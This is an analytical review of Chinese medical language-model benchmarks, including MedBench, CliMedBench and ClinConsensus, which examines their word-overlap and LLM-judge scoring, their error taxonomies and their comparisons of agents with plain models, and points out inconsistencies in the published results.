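To vary the instructions, the platform adds a prompt to each question, chosen at random from a pool of three in the published experiment. Between two complete runs, ChatGPT's overall score rose from 25.5 to 26.1 and BianQue2's fell from 5.3 to 5.1. Judging by the scores elsewhere in the paper, ChatGPT's largest change, 11%, was in the knowledge questions. Liu and colleagues write that its score changed most in language understanding and least in knowledge questions, but they seem to have mixed up the labels.

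### How word overlap scores an answer

For open-ended answers, the 2024 platform used BLEU and ROUGE-L, which compare the model's wording with a reference answer. BLEU comes from research on machine translation. In its standard form, it is

BLEU = B × (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × p<sub>3</sub> × p<sub>4</sub>)<sup>1/4</sup>

where p<sub>1</sub> is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference, p<sub>2</sub> is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. B is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. It equals e<sup>1 − r/c</sup> for an answer of c words and a reference of r words, and 1 if the answer is at least as long.

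ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. If that series has L words, a common version of the score is 2L / (c + r). Both measures run from 0 to 1, and the platform multiplies them by 100.

Suppose the reference answer is "The patient is allergic to penicillin so do not give amoxicillin". Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, so the mistake in the first answer below could kill the patient.

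| Answer | Medically | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is not allergic to penicillin so give amoxicillin | Wrong and dangerous | 39 | 86 |
| Avoid amoxicillin because of her penicillin allergy | Right | 0 | 11 |

Every word of the dangerous answer appears in the reference, and nine of them are in the same order. The safe answer shares only "amoxicillin" and "penicillin" with the reference, in the opposite order. The two texts have no two-word sequence in common, so the safe answer's BLEU score is zero. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the scores also depend on how a program divides the text.

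Real answers are longer, and good ones usually share more vocabulary with the reference, so the problem is rarely this extreme, but it does affect results. On the 2023 dataset's cases, GPT-4 scored far below ChatGPT on ROUGE-L, although the one postgraduate who rated the answers ranked GPT-4 first.

People can also miss an error in a fluent answer, as an example from Liu and colleagues shows. The question is why adrenaline is the preferred drug when the heart's ventricles stop beating. According to the reference answer, it narrows blood vessels. ChatGLM3 wrote that it widens the vessels in the rest of the body, the opposite of the effect that matters here. Liu and colleagues still call this answer comprehensive and say it covers all relevant points.

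They called scoring open-ended answers an unresolved problem and expected to improve it. By *MedBench v4* (2025), the platform had switched to an LLM judge.

### The 2024 results and the three doctors

ChatGPT had the highest overall score, 25.5 out of 100, followed by PULSE (20.4), ChatGLM3 (16.7), BenTsao (8.6) and BianQue2 (5.3). All five models are now far out of date.

Word overlap determines about half of the total score: all of the language generation score, four-fifths of the knowledge score and two-thirds of the reasoning score. Even good answers score low on it. On treatment plans, no model scored above 15 for ROUGE-L. The rule about reordering also lowers the multiple-choice scores. ChatGPT's score of 25.5 therefore doesn't mean it answered a quarter of the questions correctly.

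To check the automatic scores, Liu and colleagues took 50 open-ended questions, ten from each of five datasets. Three doctors with more than ten years' experience ranked the five models' answers to each question without knowing which model wrote which. The best answer earned five points and the worst earned one, so a model's total could range from 50 to 250. The doctors ranked the answers by how closely they agreed with the reference answer, which isn't quite the same as judging their safety or usefulness.

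| Model | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 | Platform score used for comparison | Average word overlap on the five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 209 | 195 | 212 | 25.4 | 20.2 |
| PULSE | 186 | 227 | 207 | 18.5 | 14.7 |
| ChatGLM3 | 168 | 159 | 162 | 13.5 | 12.5 |
| BenTsao | 79 | 77 | 72 | 12.3 | 8.1 |
| BianQue2 | 108 | 92 | 97 | 11.2 | 12.0 |

The doctors' rankings mostly agree with the platform's. The Spearman correlation is 0.9 for two of the doctors and 0.8 for Doctor 2, who preferred PULSE to ChatGPT. But all three doctors ranked BianQue2 above BenTsao, while the platform ranked BenTsao higher.

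Liu and colleagues see this as a limitation of BLEU and ROUGE-L, but their detailed results suggest that the choice of datasets explains it. The platform score in the table averages three whole dimensions, including two multiple-choice diagnosis datasets that the doctors saw no questions from. BenTsao scored 61.9 and 42.6 on those datasets, while BianQue2 scored 5.4 on both. The last column averages BLEU and ROUGE-L over only the five datasets that the doctors' questions came from, and there BianQue2 is ahead, as the doctors thought.

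Two of BianQue2's figures look wrong. Its overall score is 11.2, but the three dimension scores behind it average 8.8. On one of the five datasets, it has a BLEU score of 42.1 but a ROUGE-L score of 0. This is barely possible, because answers that share many phrases with the reference must also share a sequence of words with it. Without that dataset, BianQue2 still leads BenTsao, by 9.7 to about 6.

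Leaving it out reveals a more serious weakness of word overlap. ChatGPT, PULSE and ChatGLM3 then score within half a point of one another, although all three doctors placed ChatGLM3 clearly behind the other two. In 2024, word overlap could identify the weak models but was much less useful for distinguishing between the better ones.

### The datasets made from conversations

Four of the 20 datasets use conversations between doctors and patients. In all four, somebody else has already asked the questions:

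| Dataset | What the model receives | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| MedDG | The conversation so far | The doctor's next reply |
| MedHG | A conversation | The right hospital department for the patient |
| IMCS-V2-MRG | A conversation | A report on the diagnosis and treatment |
| DBMHG | A conversation | The main complaint and the medical history |

The last three test whether a model can read a conversation and extract the right information. This skill is useful in hospitals, where writing records takes up doctors' time, but it doesn't involve taking a patient's history.

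MedDG comes closest to testing the questions a model asks. *MedDG* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) collected 17,864 consultations about stomach and bowel problems from Doctor Chunyu, a Chinese website where patients consult doctors. The conversations average about 22 messages. *BRIDGE* (2025), another benchmark that uses this dataset, instructs the model to write the doctor's next response and give no explanation.

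The model is given the dialogue history, and the scoring adds another difficulty. The MedDG paper points out that doctors can often ask about symptoms in a different order. If the real doctor asked about stomach ache and then hiccups, a model that asks about hiccups first has done nothing wrong, but its words won't match the reference. On the platform, no model scored above 0.6 for BLEU or 13.8 for ROUGE-L on MedDG.

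BianQue's results show that such scores are a poor measure of a model's ability to question patients. In *BianQue*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained the model on conversations in which 46% of the doctor's replies were questions. In their own test on MedDG, it scored 19.6 for ROUGE-L and ChatGPT scored 5.5. On the platform, BianQue2 scored 9.5 and ChatGPT scored 13.8. The two tests used the same kind of score and the same dataset but ranked the models in opposite order, though the model versions, prompts and sampled questions may all have differed.

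The BianQue paper also measured whether the model asked a question at the points where the real doctor had asked one. BianQue scored 0.81 out of 1, against 0.63 for ChatGPT. This measure is closer to what matters in a consultation, although a model could score well by asking useless questions at the right moments. The platform had no such measure. BianQue2 came last overall there, largely because it scored close to zero on multiple-choice questions and on tasks that require a fixed output format.

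### What kinds of mistakes the models made

*Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models Based on MedBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, JMIR AI, July 2026) examines the mistakes that leading models made on MedBench, using answers from June to December 2024. Six of the seven authors work at the laboratory that runs MedBench.

The ten models were the highest-ranked on the platform: AntAngelMed, Citrus-2.0, fusiontech-Med, GPT-4, hunyuan-med, INF-Med, TeleChat2, UNI-GPT, WHU_Med and zhuomuniao-Med. The researchers ran the publicly available models, and the developers of the others connected theirs to the platform. All ten models received the same prompt templates.

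By this time the scoring of open-ended answers had changed. Each question had a list of key points, and a model's score was the average share of those points that its answers covered. This avoids some of the problems of word overlap, but a model doesn't lose marks for adding something harmful. Because the scoring changed, comparing these scores with ChatGPT's 25.5 doesn't measure how much models had improved.

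Three experts then sorted the mistakes into eight types:

- omission, where the answer leaves out a required point
- hallucination, where it contains invented facts
- format mismatch, where it ignores the required layout
- causal reasoning deficiency, where it infers too much or too little
- contextual inconsistency, where it contradicts itself or is irrelevant
- unanswered, where the model refuses or gives no usable reply
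- output error, where the answer is completely wrong
- deficiency in medical language generation, where it uses everyday words in a professional document

Omissions were the most common error, making up 4,723 of 11,909 errors (40%). Causal reasoning deficiencies made up 17%, hallucinations 16% and format mismatches 11%. These shares varied a lot between dimensions.

| Dimension | Average score (0 to 1) | Errors | Most common type |
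|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge question answering | 0.86 | 3,703 | Omission, 44% |
| Language generation | 0.76 | 1,530 | Hallucination, 64% |
| Language understanding | 0.71 | 5,784 | Omission, 34% |
| Complex reasoning | 0.72 | 891 | Omission, 96% |

In complex reasoning, 858 of the 891 errors (96.3%) were omissions. The abstract reports this as a "staggering 96.3% omission rate in critical reasoning tasks", which sounds like the share of answers with an omission. That share is unknown, because the paper gives the same numbers for errors as for total responses in all four dimensions, and they can't both be right.

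The paper's warning about safety is also hard to interpret. On safety and ethics questions, the models had an accuracy of 0.80 and a "robustness" of 0.79 when the options were reordered, which the paper calls alarming. It says a response counted only if the model chose the right answer in all ten orderings. (The preprint, *Benchmarking Chinese Medical LLMs* (2025), has five.) By that rule, 0.79 would mean the models were almost perfectly consistent. But on knowledge questions, their robustness was 0.94 and their accuracy only 0.86, which the rule wouldn't allow if both scores came from the same questions. Elsewhere the paper defines robustness as giving the same answer every time, whether right or wrong. By that definition, the models changed their answers on about a fifth of the safety questions, which would be a real concern.

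The examples show that the error types overlap, and the paper acknowledges that sorting them was partly subjective. One question asks for the definition of agranulocytosis, a severe shortage of a type of white blood cell. The model described the condition at length but left out the threshold that defines it. The paper labels this a hallucination, though it looks more like an omission. In another case, the model said that a man with intestinal bleeding had poor eating habits, which his record doesn't mention. The paper labels this a contextual inconsistency, although it fits the definition of a hallucination.

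A clear omission may also be fairly minor. When asked for the signs of intestinal tuberculosis, a model named fever, night sweats, abdominal pain, a lump in the abdomen, and diarrhoea alternating with constipation. The main key point it missed was anaemia.

One of the causal reasoning errors concerns a seven-year-old boy with abdominal pain, fever and jaundice. His CT scan shows a hugely enlarged bile duct, and the expected answer is congenital dilation of the bile duct. The model mentioned the scan but diagnosed only a blockage, and it recommended an ultrasound and more detailed imaging to find the cause. It should have drawn more from the scan it already had. Still, more imaging would be a reasonable next step in a hospital, and the results might have led the model to the right diagnosis. MedBench doesn't provide those results or let the model revise its first answer.

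## MedBench v4: separate tests for models and agents

Ding and colleagues released MedBench v4, the next major version of the Shanghai platform, in November 2025. It has separate tests, called tracks, for language models, multimodal models (which take images as well as text) and agents. An agent is a language model with tools, memory or a multi-step procedure added. For example, it might look up a patient's allergies in a hospital database, draft a prescription, and check the draft before replying.

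In the published results, agents scored far higher than plain models, especially on safety. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' added procedures. They may be partly right, but the scores can't establish this because the agents appear to have taken a different test from the models.

### The three tracks

The platform now holds more than 700,000 items, up from about 300,000 in 2024, across 24 main specialties and 91 subspecialties. Clinicians from more than 500 hospitals, medical societies and academic centres reviewed the items. At least two healthcare professionals wrote and labelled each text dataset, and senior experts settled their disagreements. For open-ended questions, reviewers wrote the key points for scoring and marked where doctors can reasonably disagree.

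| Track | Datasets | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 36 | Language understanding, language generation, knowledge, reasoning, safety and ethics |
| Multimodal models | 10 | Reading images and scanned text, combining images with text, clinical decisions that depend on images |
| Agents | 14 | Planning, tool use, recognising intentions and roles, long texts, collaboration, safety |

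The text track keeps the five dimensions of the 2024 platform, but its tasks now include administrative work, such as reviewing insurance claims or checking whether a patient's care followed the standard pathway.

Developers can still upload answers, but they can now also connect a model to the platform, which sends it the questions directly. This probably makes it harder to have a doctor write the answers, but developers could still substitute a stronger model.

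### How v4 scores answers

For single-choice questions, v4 keeps the 2024 rule about shuffled options. Ding and colleagues also call each shuffled version a separate item, which is a little confusing.

For open-ended answers, v4 replaces word overlap with two measures. One is the recall of key points, the kind of score Jiang and colleagues used. If one answer covers three of its four key points and another covers one of its two, their recalls are 0.75 and 0.5, and the average is 0.625. Each answer counts equally, however many key points it has.

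The other measure is a mark from an LLM judge, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. According to the methods section, the judge gives separate marks on a five-point scale for medical correctness, professionalism, compliance and safety, and practical usefulness. But under each of the published prompts, the judge has to give a single whole number from 0 to 5. Ding and colleagues don't explain how they combine the judge's mark with the recall of key points.

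The prompts penalize dangerous advice more heavily than CMB's scoring did. On general health questions, an answer that seriously violates clinical safety gets 0. On medication questions, an answer can drop from 5 to 4 for leaving out when the patient should come back or how to store the drug. But the prompts also instruct the judge to deduct points for reasonable advice that goes beyond the reference answer, so a model could lose points for adding a useful warning that the reference left out.

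To check the judge, Ding and colleagues had 1,000 licensed medical professionals rate a random sample of about 20% of the items. Several experts rated each answer on the same rubric, and the researchers combined their marks. Cohen's kappa between the experts and the judge was above 0.82 "on key tasks". That is high for free-text answers, but the paper doesn't name the key tasks or give the kappa for the others. It also doesn't say whether a 4 from the judge and a 5 from the experts counted as a full or partial disagreement, which can change kappa a lot. In a check of MedBench v5 seven months later, Ding and colleagues found a kappa of 0.32.

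### The results of November 2025

| Track | Average score (0 to 100) | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 54.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (62.5), Grok 4 (60.9), o4-mini (56.8) |
| Multimodal models | 47.5 | GPT-5 (54.9), Gemini 2.5 Pro (53.5), o4-mini (52.8) |
| Agents | 79.8 | Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (85.3), Gemini (85.1) and GPT (84.1) |

All of these models are now at least a year old. In the text track, Claude was best at knowledge, generation and reasoning, while Grok was relatively strong at understanding documents and checking them for errors. In the multimodal track, GPT-5 was relatively strong at reading images, o4-mini was best at combining images with text, and Claude was best at decisions such as treatment recommendations. Two specialised medical models, MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-Vision, did worse than the strongest general models on most image tasks.

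The plain models scored much lower for safety and ethics than in other areas, averaging 18.4 compared with roughly 58 to 60 for knowledge, generation and reasoning. The agents averaged 73.4 for safety and ethics, and the best one, built on Claude, scored 88.9.

Safety has a large effect on the overall comparison. Ding and colleagues average scores on five dimensions for plain models and six for agents. Removing safety from those averages leaves about 63 for plain models and 81 for agents, which narrows the gap from 26 points to 18.

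The two averages may also cover different models. The abstract mentions 15 models, but the paper names only ten, and it gives five as examples of models that the researchers turned into agents. If the 15 are ten plain models and five agents, the agents' average covers only the stronger models. Comparing Claude with the agent built on it avoids this problem and gives a gap of 23 points (62.5 against 85.3). The researchers ran each item three times but did no significance tests, and they call the differences between tracks purely descriptive.

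### Whether the agents took the same test

Agents averaged 73.4 on safety and ethics and base models averaged 18.4, but apparently on different tasks. Ding and colleagues write that the comparison is "on the same tasks", yet they list two separate safety datasets for the agent track, MedShield and MedDefend, while the 18.4 comes from the safety dimension of the text track.

The v4 paper doesn't name the text track's safety datasets. The v5 paper lists two, MedSafety and MedEthics. Bian and colleagues, from the same laboratory, were already using MedSafety in May 2025, so it was probably part of v4 as well.

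| | Text track | Agent track |
|---|---|---|
| Safety datasets | Probably MedSafety and MedEthics | MedShield and MedDefend |
| What the system receives | Multiple-choice questions about regulations, safety standards and medical ethics | Ethically sensitive prompts and attempts at manipulation |
| What a good score requires | Knowing the right answer | Following safety norms and resisting the manipulation |
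| Average in v4 | 18.4 | 73.4 |

These are different abilities. A model might refuse to reveal a patient's records to a stranger but fail to identify the rule that covers organ donation. Another might identify every rule correctly but still comply with a cleverly worded request to break one.

The appendices don't describe the tools, memory or safety checks that the agents had. They contain four prompts for the judge, two for text answers and two for images, but no prompts for agents. According to the section on the experimental setup, models ran "without tools or external retrieval". If that includes the agents, it contradicts the explanation for their scores. It probably describes only the plain models, in which case the paper omits the agents' setup.

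To measure the effect of the procedures, the researchers would need to run each model both ways on the same datasets. The published averages fill only two of the four cells that this requires:

| | Text datasets | Agent datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 54.1 | Not reported |
| Agent | Not reported | 79.8 |

The difference between 54.1 and 79.8 therefore reflects both the procedures and the change of test. Ding and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their discussion, saying that the agent track deliberately features tool use and complex workflows, which suit agents better than they suit a basic chat interface.

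The v5 results suggest that scores depend heavily on which test is used. Eleven of the 14 agent datasets keep their names in v5. The v5 paper reports scores on both tracks for ten models and describes no added procedures for the agent track. All ten scored 26 to 29 points higher on the agent track than on the text track. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored 96.7 on the agent track and 69.2 on the text track. MedGemma 1.5, which has only four billion parameters, scored 72.9 and 43.9.

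A small model would normally gain less from tools and planning than a large one, so the similar gaps look more like a difference in difficulty or scoring. This evidence is indirect, since the laboratory may have changed the datasets between versions and the models are newer. But the average gap in v4 was also 26 points.

Scoring could account for some of it. In v5, an LLM judge alone scores ten of those eleven agent datasets, but only two of the 36 text datasets. The nine large general models scored between 96 and 100 on one of the two, writing teaching cases, and between 76 and 84 on the other, health education for the public. They scored only 54 to 58 on a third writing task, explaining medical terms to patients, where the score also includes recall of key points. The three tasks may differ in difficulty, but scoring by an LLM judge alone seems to be fairly generous.

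MedBench v4 therefore gives no usable estimate of how much agent procedures help, but they could still be useful. For example, a step that checks a prescription against the patient's allergies would probably prevent some mistakes.

### Why plain models may have scored so low on safety

The test conditions could explain the average of 18.4 in several ways, so it may not mean that leading models gave unsafe answers four times out of five. These explanations are all inferences, because Ding and colleagues did not vary the conditions one at a time.

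The most likely explanation is the rule about shuffled options. For example, if each question had five orderings and the answers were independent, a model that was right 71% of the time would score about 18. The rule also applies to exam questions in other dimensions, but their averages include open-ended tasks as well. Judging by the list in the v5 paper, safety and ethics is the only text dimension that consists entirely of multiple-choice questions, so the rule would lower its score the most.

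An earlier study from the laboratory gives this explanation some support. *Benchmarking Ethical and Safety Risks of Healthcare LLMs in China* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,000 questions with reference answers, covering 11 topics in medical ethics and nine in safety. One asks how an AI assistant should respond when a family wants the doctor to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. Qwen2.5-32B, an older and fairly small model, answered 42.7% correctly, more than twice the leading models' average on v4's safety questions. The paper mentions no rule about reordering.

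The comparison is rough because the questions differ. Bian and colleagues are also vague about their methods, describing the other model they tested only as "DeepSeek", with an approximate size. Still, it would be surprising if GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than half as much knowledge of medical ethics as Qwen2.5-32B. On v5, the nine large general models scored between 47 and 69 on MedSafety and between 42 and 61 on MedEthics, which is weak but far above 18.

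Bian and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B on 10,000 of their questions. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose to 50.8%, and its MedSafety score also improved. They offer the data on MedBench's website, so any developer can do the same. A higher MedSafety score may therefore mean only that a model was trained on similar questions.

The limit on answer length could also have lowered scores. Ding and colleagues capped each answer at 512 tokens, which are short pieces of text, in Chinese often a character or two each. A full treatment plan might not fit, and one cut off halfway would lose its remaining key points. Some models also write out long reasoning before they answer. If the cap included this reasoning, a model could run out of tokens before answering even a multiple-choice question. But the cap can't have ruined the scores of all such models, because Grok 4 and o4-mini both reason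 this way and came second and third.

An agent that works in several steps may get 512 tokens for each one. If so, part of its advantage would come from a larger total token limit, which a hospital could also give a plain model by changing one setting.

The third restriction limited the question and any earlier dialogue to a combined 2,048 tokens, a tiny context for 2025, when leading models could take in whole books. Longer hospital records would have been cut short. The restriction probably mattered less for safety, since most multiple-choice questions are brief. Some agents scored close to the maximum on long conversations and documents, so either they had a larger context or a memory that the plain models lacked, or the texts weren't very long.

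### Whether anyone answers the agent

The agent track could in principle include a person or program that responds to the system being tested, which the text track lacks. The groups below come from the v4 paper. Most details about the system's inputs come from the v5 paper's descriptions of datasets with the same names, so they may not match v4 exactly.

| Group | Datasets | What the system works from |
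|---|---|---|
| Planning | MedDecomp, MedPathPlan, MedCOT, MedReflect | A written goal or case, or in MedReflect a plan that contains errors |
| Tools | MedRetAPI, MedCallAPI, MedDBOps | A request that calls for a search, a command or a database operation |
| Intentions and roles | MedIntentID, MedRoleAdapt | A conversation with its full context, or a role and something to communicate |
| Long texts | MedLongConv, MedLongQA | A long series of conversations, or a long document |
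| Collaboration | MedCollab | A scenario that involves several specialties or systems |
| Safety | MedShield, MedDefend | A sensitive or manipulative prompt |

In MedIntentID, the system reads a finished conversation and classifies what the speaker wants, much as the models did with the conversation datasets of 2024. MedLongConv tests whether a system can keep track of a patient over many exchanges, for example during the treatment of a chronic disease. It probably supplies those exchanges too, though neither paper says who wrote the system's side.

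MedCollab sounds more interactive because, in the v4 paper, it simulates a consultation between specialists whose views the agent has to combine. According to the v5 description, it tests how well a system divides up and coordinates work, which a model can do by writing a plan. The nine large general models all scored between 99 and 100 on it in v5. They would probably not all score this high if the test included the disagreements, misunderstandings and late replies that occur among real specialists.

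The tool datasets have a similar limitation. The v5 paper describes MedRetAPI and MedCallAPI as tests of whether a model writes a suitable query or a valid command. Neither description mentions the model receiving a result. An agent in a hospital would also have to notice when a search returned the wrong patient or nothing, and try again.

Neither paper describes a simulated patient for any of the 14 datasets. The upload option also suggests there isn't one, because a developer who downloads the questions, runs the system privately and uploads the answers gets no replies from the platform while the system is answering. A dataset could include a program that plays the patient on the developer's own computer, but the v4 paper doesn't mention one.

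So the agent track is most likely static question answering too, with longer and more practical tasks. An agent planning care for the woman with a fever and cough could get credit for writing "ask whether anyone at home has tuberculosis", but it would never learn that her father has been coughing for months or have to change the plan in response.

### "Benchmarked clinical readiness"

The abstract concludes that agent procedures "can markedly enhance benchmarked clinical readiness without sacrificing capability". MedBench v4 doesn't provide evidence for the claim "without sacrificing capability". The researchers would have to compare the agent with the plain model on the same ordinary medical tasks to find out whether a safety check makes the agent worse at them, for instance by causing it to refuse harmless questions.

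The word "benchmarked" limits the claim about readiness to performance on the test. Clinical readiness concerns a specific task with real patients, whereas the agents' overall score averages planning, tool use, long documents and several other skills. An agent could score 85 overall and still be bad at the task a hospital wants it for.

Ding and colleagues are more cautious in the body of the paper. They write that better benchmark scores don't guarantee safety, and that reducing risk in practice will require prospective validation (studies planned in advance that follow a system's use in real care). They also acknowledge that most of their data comes from large hospitals and academic centres, so the results may not apply to poorer regions.

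Yet the same discussion recommends MedBench to hospital managers and regulators as an objective way to assess whether a model is ready for deployment. This is hard to reconcile with the call for prospective studies. If those studies are still needed, a MedBench score can at most help a hospital decide which systems to study. Even this use is difficult for the v4 agents, because the paper doesn't describe how the researchers built them. A hospital that wanted to try the agent that scored 88.9 on safety would not know what to install.

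## Open-ended written cases: ClinConsensus and CSEDB

ClinConsensus (2026) and CSEDB (2025) are Chinese benchmarks that present realistic cases, let the model write freely and score its answers against a rubric. This brings them closer to medical practice than exam questions and lets them detect problems that exam questions can't, such as a missing warning. They are still static question answering, because no patient replies to the model.

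Ouyang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had moved in this direction earlier with *CliMedBench*. They called medical exams inefficient indicators of clinical performance and drew most of their 33,735 questions from the records of top-tier Chinese hospitals. The questions cover 14 clinical scenarios, including choosing examinations for patients, putting the steps of an operation in order and giving discharge instructions.

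The source of the questions changed more than their format. In ten of the 14 scenarios, the model still picks an answer from a list. One scenario draws on the same source as the basic knowledge questions but adds a false reference to each question. The 11 models' average accuracy fell from 47.3% to 8.3%, and GPT-4's fell from 70.8% to 25.0%. Models of that period apparently tended to rely on whatever the question contained.

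Ouyang and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.943 with the MedBench leaderboard as evidence that CliMedBench is reliable, but this support is weak. Two rankings of six models have exactly this correlation if they differ only by swapping two adjacent models, so the comparison may have covered only six. And if exams are poor indicators, close agreement with a leaderboard that relied partly on exam questions is not clear evidence of reliability.

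### How ClinConsensus writes its rubrics

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), first released in March 2026, is a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese cases without answer options, covering 36 specialties and 12 types of task. About 53% of the cases involve planning treatment and 46% involve differential diagnosis. Others involve explaining drug instructions, interpreting lab results or planning follow-up. The user is a professional, such as a doctor or nurse, in about 60% of the cases and a patient, relative or other layperson in the rest.

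Physicians wrote the cases from scratch or from real cases with identifying details removed. For each case, they also wrote 30 case-specific criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. They could consult a list of 73 general criteria, such as whether the answer puts warning symptoms first. The work involved 141 physicians and took 8 to 16 hours per case, or roughly 30,000 hours in total before quality control.

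One case describes a 62-year-old man who has had high blood pressure for ten years. He developed chest tightness and palpitations on exertion, and then chest pain at night with sweating. The user wants to know how the symptoms relate to his blood pressure, what the likely causes are, and what to do now and later. The criteria include:

- treating the situation as an emergency
- listing warning symptoms early in the answer
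- recommending a proper work-up, which here means an ECG and a blood test for heart damage
- pointing out missing information, such as his current vital signs
- warning about the risks of prescription drugs
- giving advice on follow-up

A multiple-choice question about this man could test whether a model recognises a possible heart attack, but not whether it would tell him to call an ambulance if the pain came back. A rubric can detect when a written answer leaves out that advice.

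But every criterion counts equally, so an answer that left out the emergency and met all the other criteria would score 29 out of 30. As with MedBench's key points, an answer loses no points for adding something harmful unless one of the 30 criteria covers it.

The cases are deliberately harder than average. Zheng and colleagues had experts grade answers from DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and discarded any case on which the models scored 50% or more. This keeps the benchmark useful for comparing strong models, but it means the scores don't estimate how models would do on ordinary cases.

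### The thresholded score

Zheng and colleagues argue that the simplest way to score a model, averaging the share of criteria its answers meet, gives credit to unusable answers. In their example, an answer with some general medical background but no risk assessment or urgent steps meets six of the 30 criteria and would score 20%.

Their alternative, called CACS@*k*, gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than *k* criteria. If an answer meets *s* of 30 criteria, its score is

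100 × max(0, s − k + 1) / (30 − k + 1)

and a model's score is the average over all cases. With the current threshold of 10, the formula becomes 100 × max(0, s − 9) / 21.

| Criteria met | Plain percentage | CACS@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 9 | 30.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 4.8 |
| 15 | 50.0 | 28.6 |
| 29 | 96.7 | 95.2 |
| 30 | 100 | 100 |

In March, CACS stood for "Clinically Applicable Consistency Score", but its formula doesn't reward consistency. Suppose one model meets 10 criteria on each of two cases, while another meets 20 on the first and none on the second. Both average 10 criteria per case, but the consistent model gets 4.8 and the erratic one gets 26.2, because the score for an answer can't fall below zero.

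In the May 2026 revision, Zheng and colleagues changed the paper's title and renamed the measure the "Clinician-Anchored Coverage Score". The new name is narrower and more accurate, since an answer can cover many of the listed points without being clinically applicable.

CACS@10 ranks the 11 models in the revision in the same order as a plain average does. Varying the threshold between 6 and 16 changes the order very little.

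### What physicians scored

Zheng and colleagues set the threshold by having physicians answer some of the cases. In the March version, attending physicians from top-tier hospitals answered 250 cases and met an average of 7 criteria, so the threshold was 7. In the revision, physicians answered 285 cases and met an average of 10.19 criteria, so the threshold is now 10. The 135 physicians who wrote or scored these answers included 80 residents, who are still in training.

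So a typical physician's answer met about a third of the criteria. Zheng and colleagues explain that doctors write down the most important points from the viewpoint of their own specialty and don't try to list everything. This is reasonable, but it makes the scores hard to interpret. An answer that matches the physicians' average gets about 5 out of 100, so a model that scores 30 isn't necessarily worse than a doctor and has probably covered more of the listed points than the doctors did.

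The longer list may not be better for patients. A frightened man with chest pain, for example, may need only three sentences. The paper checked whether the score simply rewards length and found almost no correlation overall (0.06), but a higher one (0.21) after controlling for the model and the case.

### The two judges

Scoring 11 models on 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each takes 825,000 decisions, all made by an LLM judge. For each one, the judge receives the conversation, the model's answer and one criterion, and returns a yes or no with a short explanation.

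The revision uses two judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with strict instructions and Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Zheng and colleagues trained on physicians' decisions. Other researchers could run Qwen3-8B on their own computers.

The March version compares its judges with physicians using macro-F1, which averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so a judge can't do well by always choosing the more common answer. GPT-4.1, the oldest general model, agreed with physicians best, scoring 0.815. GPT-5.1 and an earlier version of the trained judge also had respectable scores, at 0.775 and 0.765.

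GPT-5.1 is the stricter of the two current judges. It accepted fewer criteria than the trained judge for every model, by an average of 8.7 percentage points, or about 2.6 criteria per answer. For answers already above the threshold, that difference changes CACS@10 by about 12 points, more than the gap between the second model and the tenth. The two judges' rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.79. GPT-5.2 came first with both, but Qwen3.5 Plus entered the top three only with the trained judge. Qwen3.5 Plus is an Alibaba model, the trained judge is built on another, and the paper also comes from Alibaba. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to prefer a judge from a company with no model in the test.

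Physicians don't always agree either. In one case, a patient with long-standing diabetes reports dizziness, chest tightness on exertion and nearly fainting. Two groups of physicians agreed closely about Grok 4.1 Fast's answer, with a macro-F1 of 0.92, but their agreement about Claude Opus 4.6's answer was only 0.25. Claude's answer was broadly right, but the groups differed on whether general advice met criteria that asked for specific steps. No judge can resolve this kind of disagreement, because it comes from how the criteria are written.

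### What the models scored

The revision gives separate scores for laypeople's and professionals' cases. The last column is their weighted average.

| Model | Laypeople | Professionals | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 33 |
| Baichuan M3 | 31.0 | 25.7 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.2 | 28.0 | 27 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 26.1 | 27.1 | 27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.0 | 24.4 | 24 |
| Qwen3-Max | 22.3 | 23.7 | 23 |
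| DeepSeek V3.2 | 22.9 | 23.3 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.0 | 23.8 | 23 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 19.9 | 20.6 | 20 |
| GLM-5 | 19.5 | 20.4 | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 16.3 | 18 |

Newer models have since overtaken the leaders. By the formula, GPT-5.2's score of 33 means that its answers met at most about 16 of the 30 criteria on average, not that a third of its answers were usable.

Baichuan M3's rise since March is harder to explain. It scored 24.3 in March, second to last among 15 models, and about 28 in May, second among 11. Raising the threshold from 7 to 10 could not have raised its score, so something else must have changed, perhaps the judge's instructions or the model's settings. A hospital that relied on the March table might have rejected a model that ranked second in May.

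Zheng and colleagues also sorted the failures in low-scoring answers into types, but did not estimate how common each type is. Some answers left out the signs that should send a patient to hospital. Others gave a generic treatment plan with no order of steps, or named a drug without its dose limits and interactions. A fluent answer can have all these faults, and it would still have scored nearly full marks on CMB-Clin's fluency scale.

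### CSEDB and its weights

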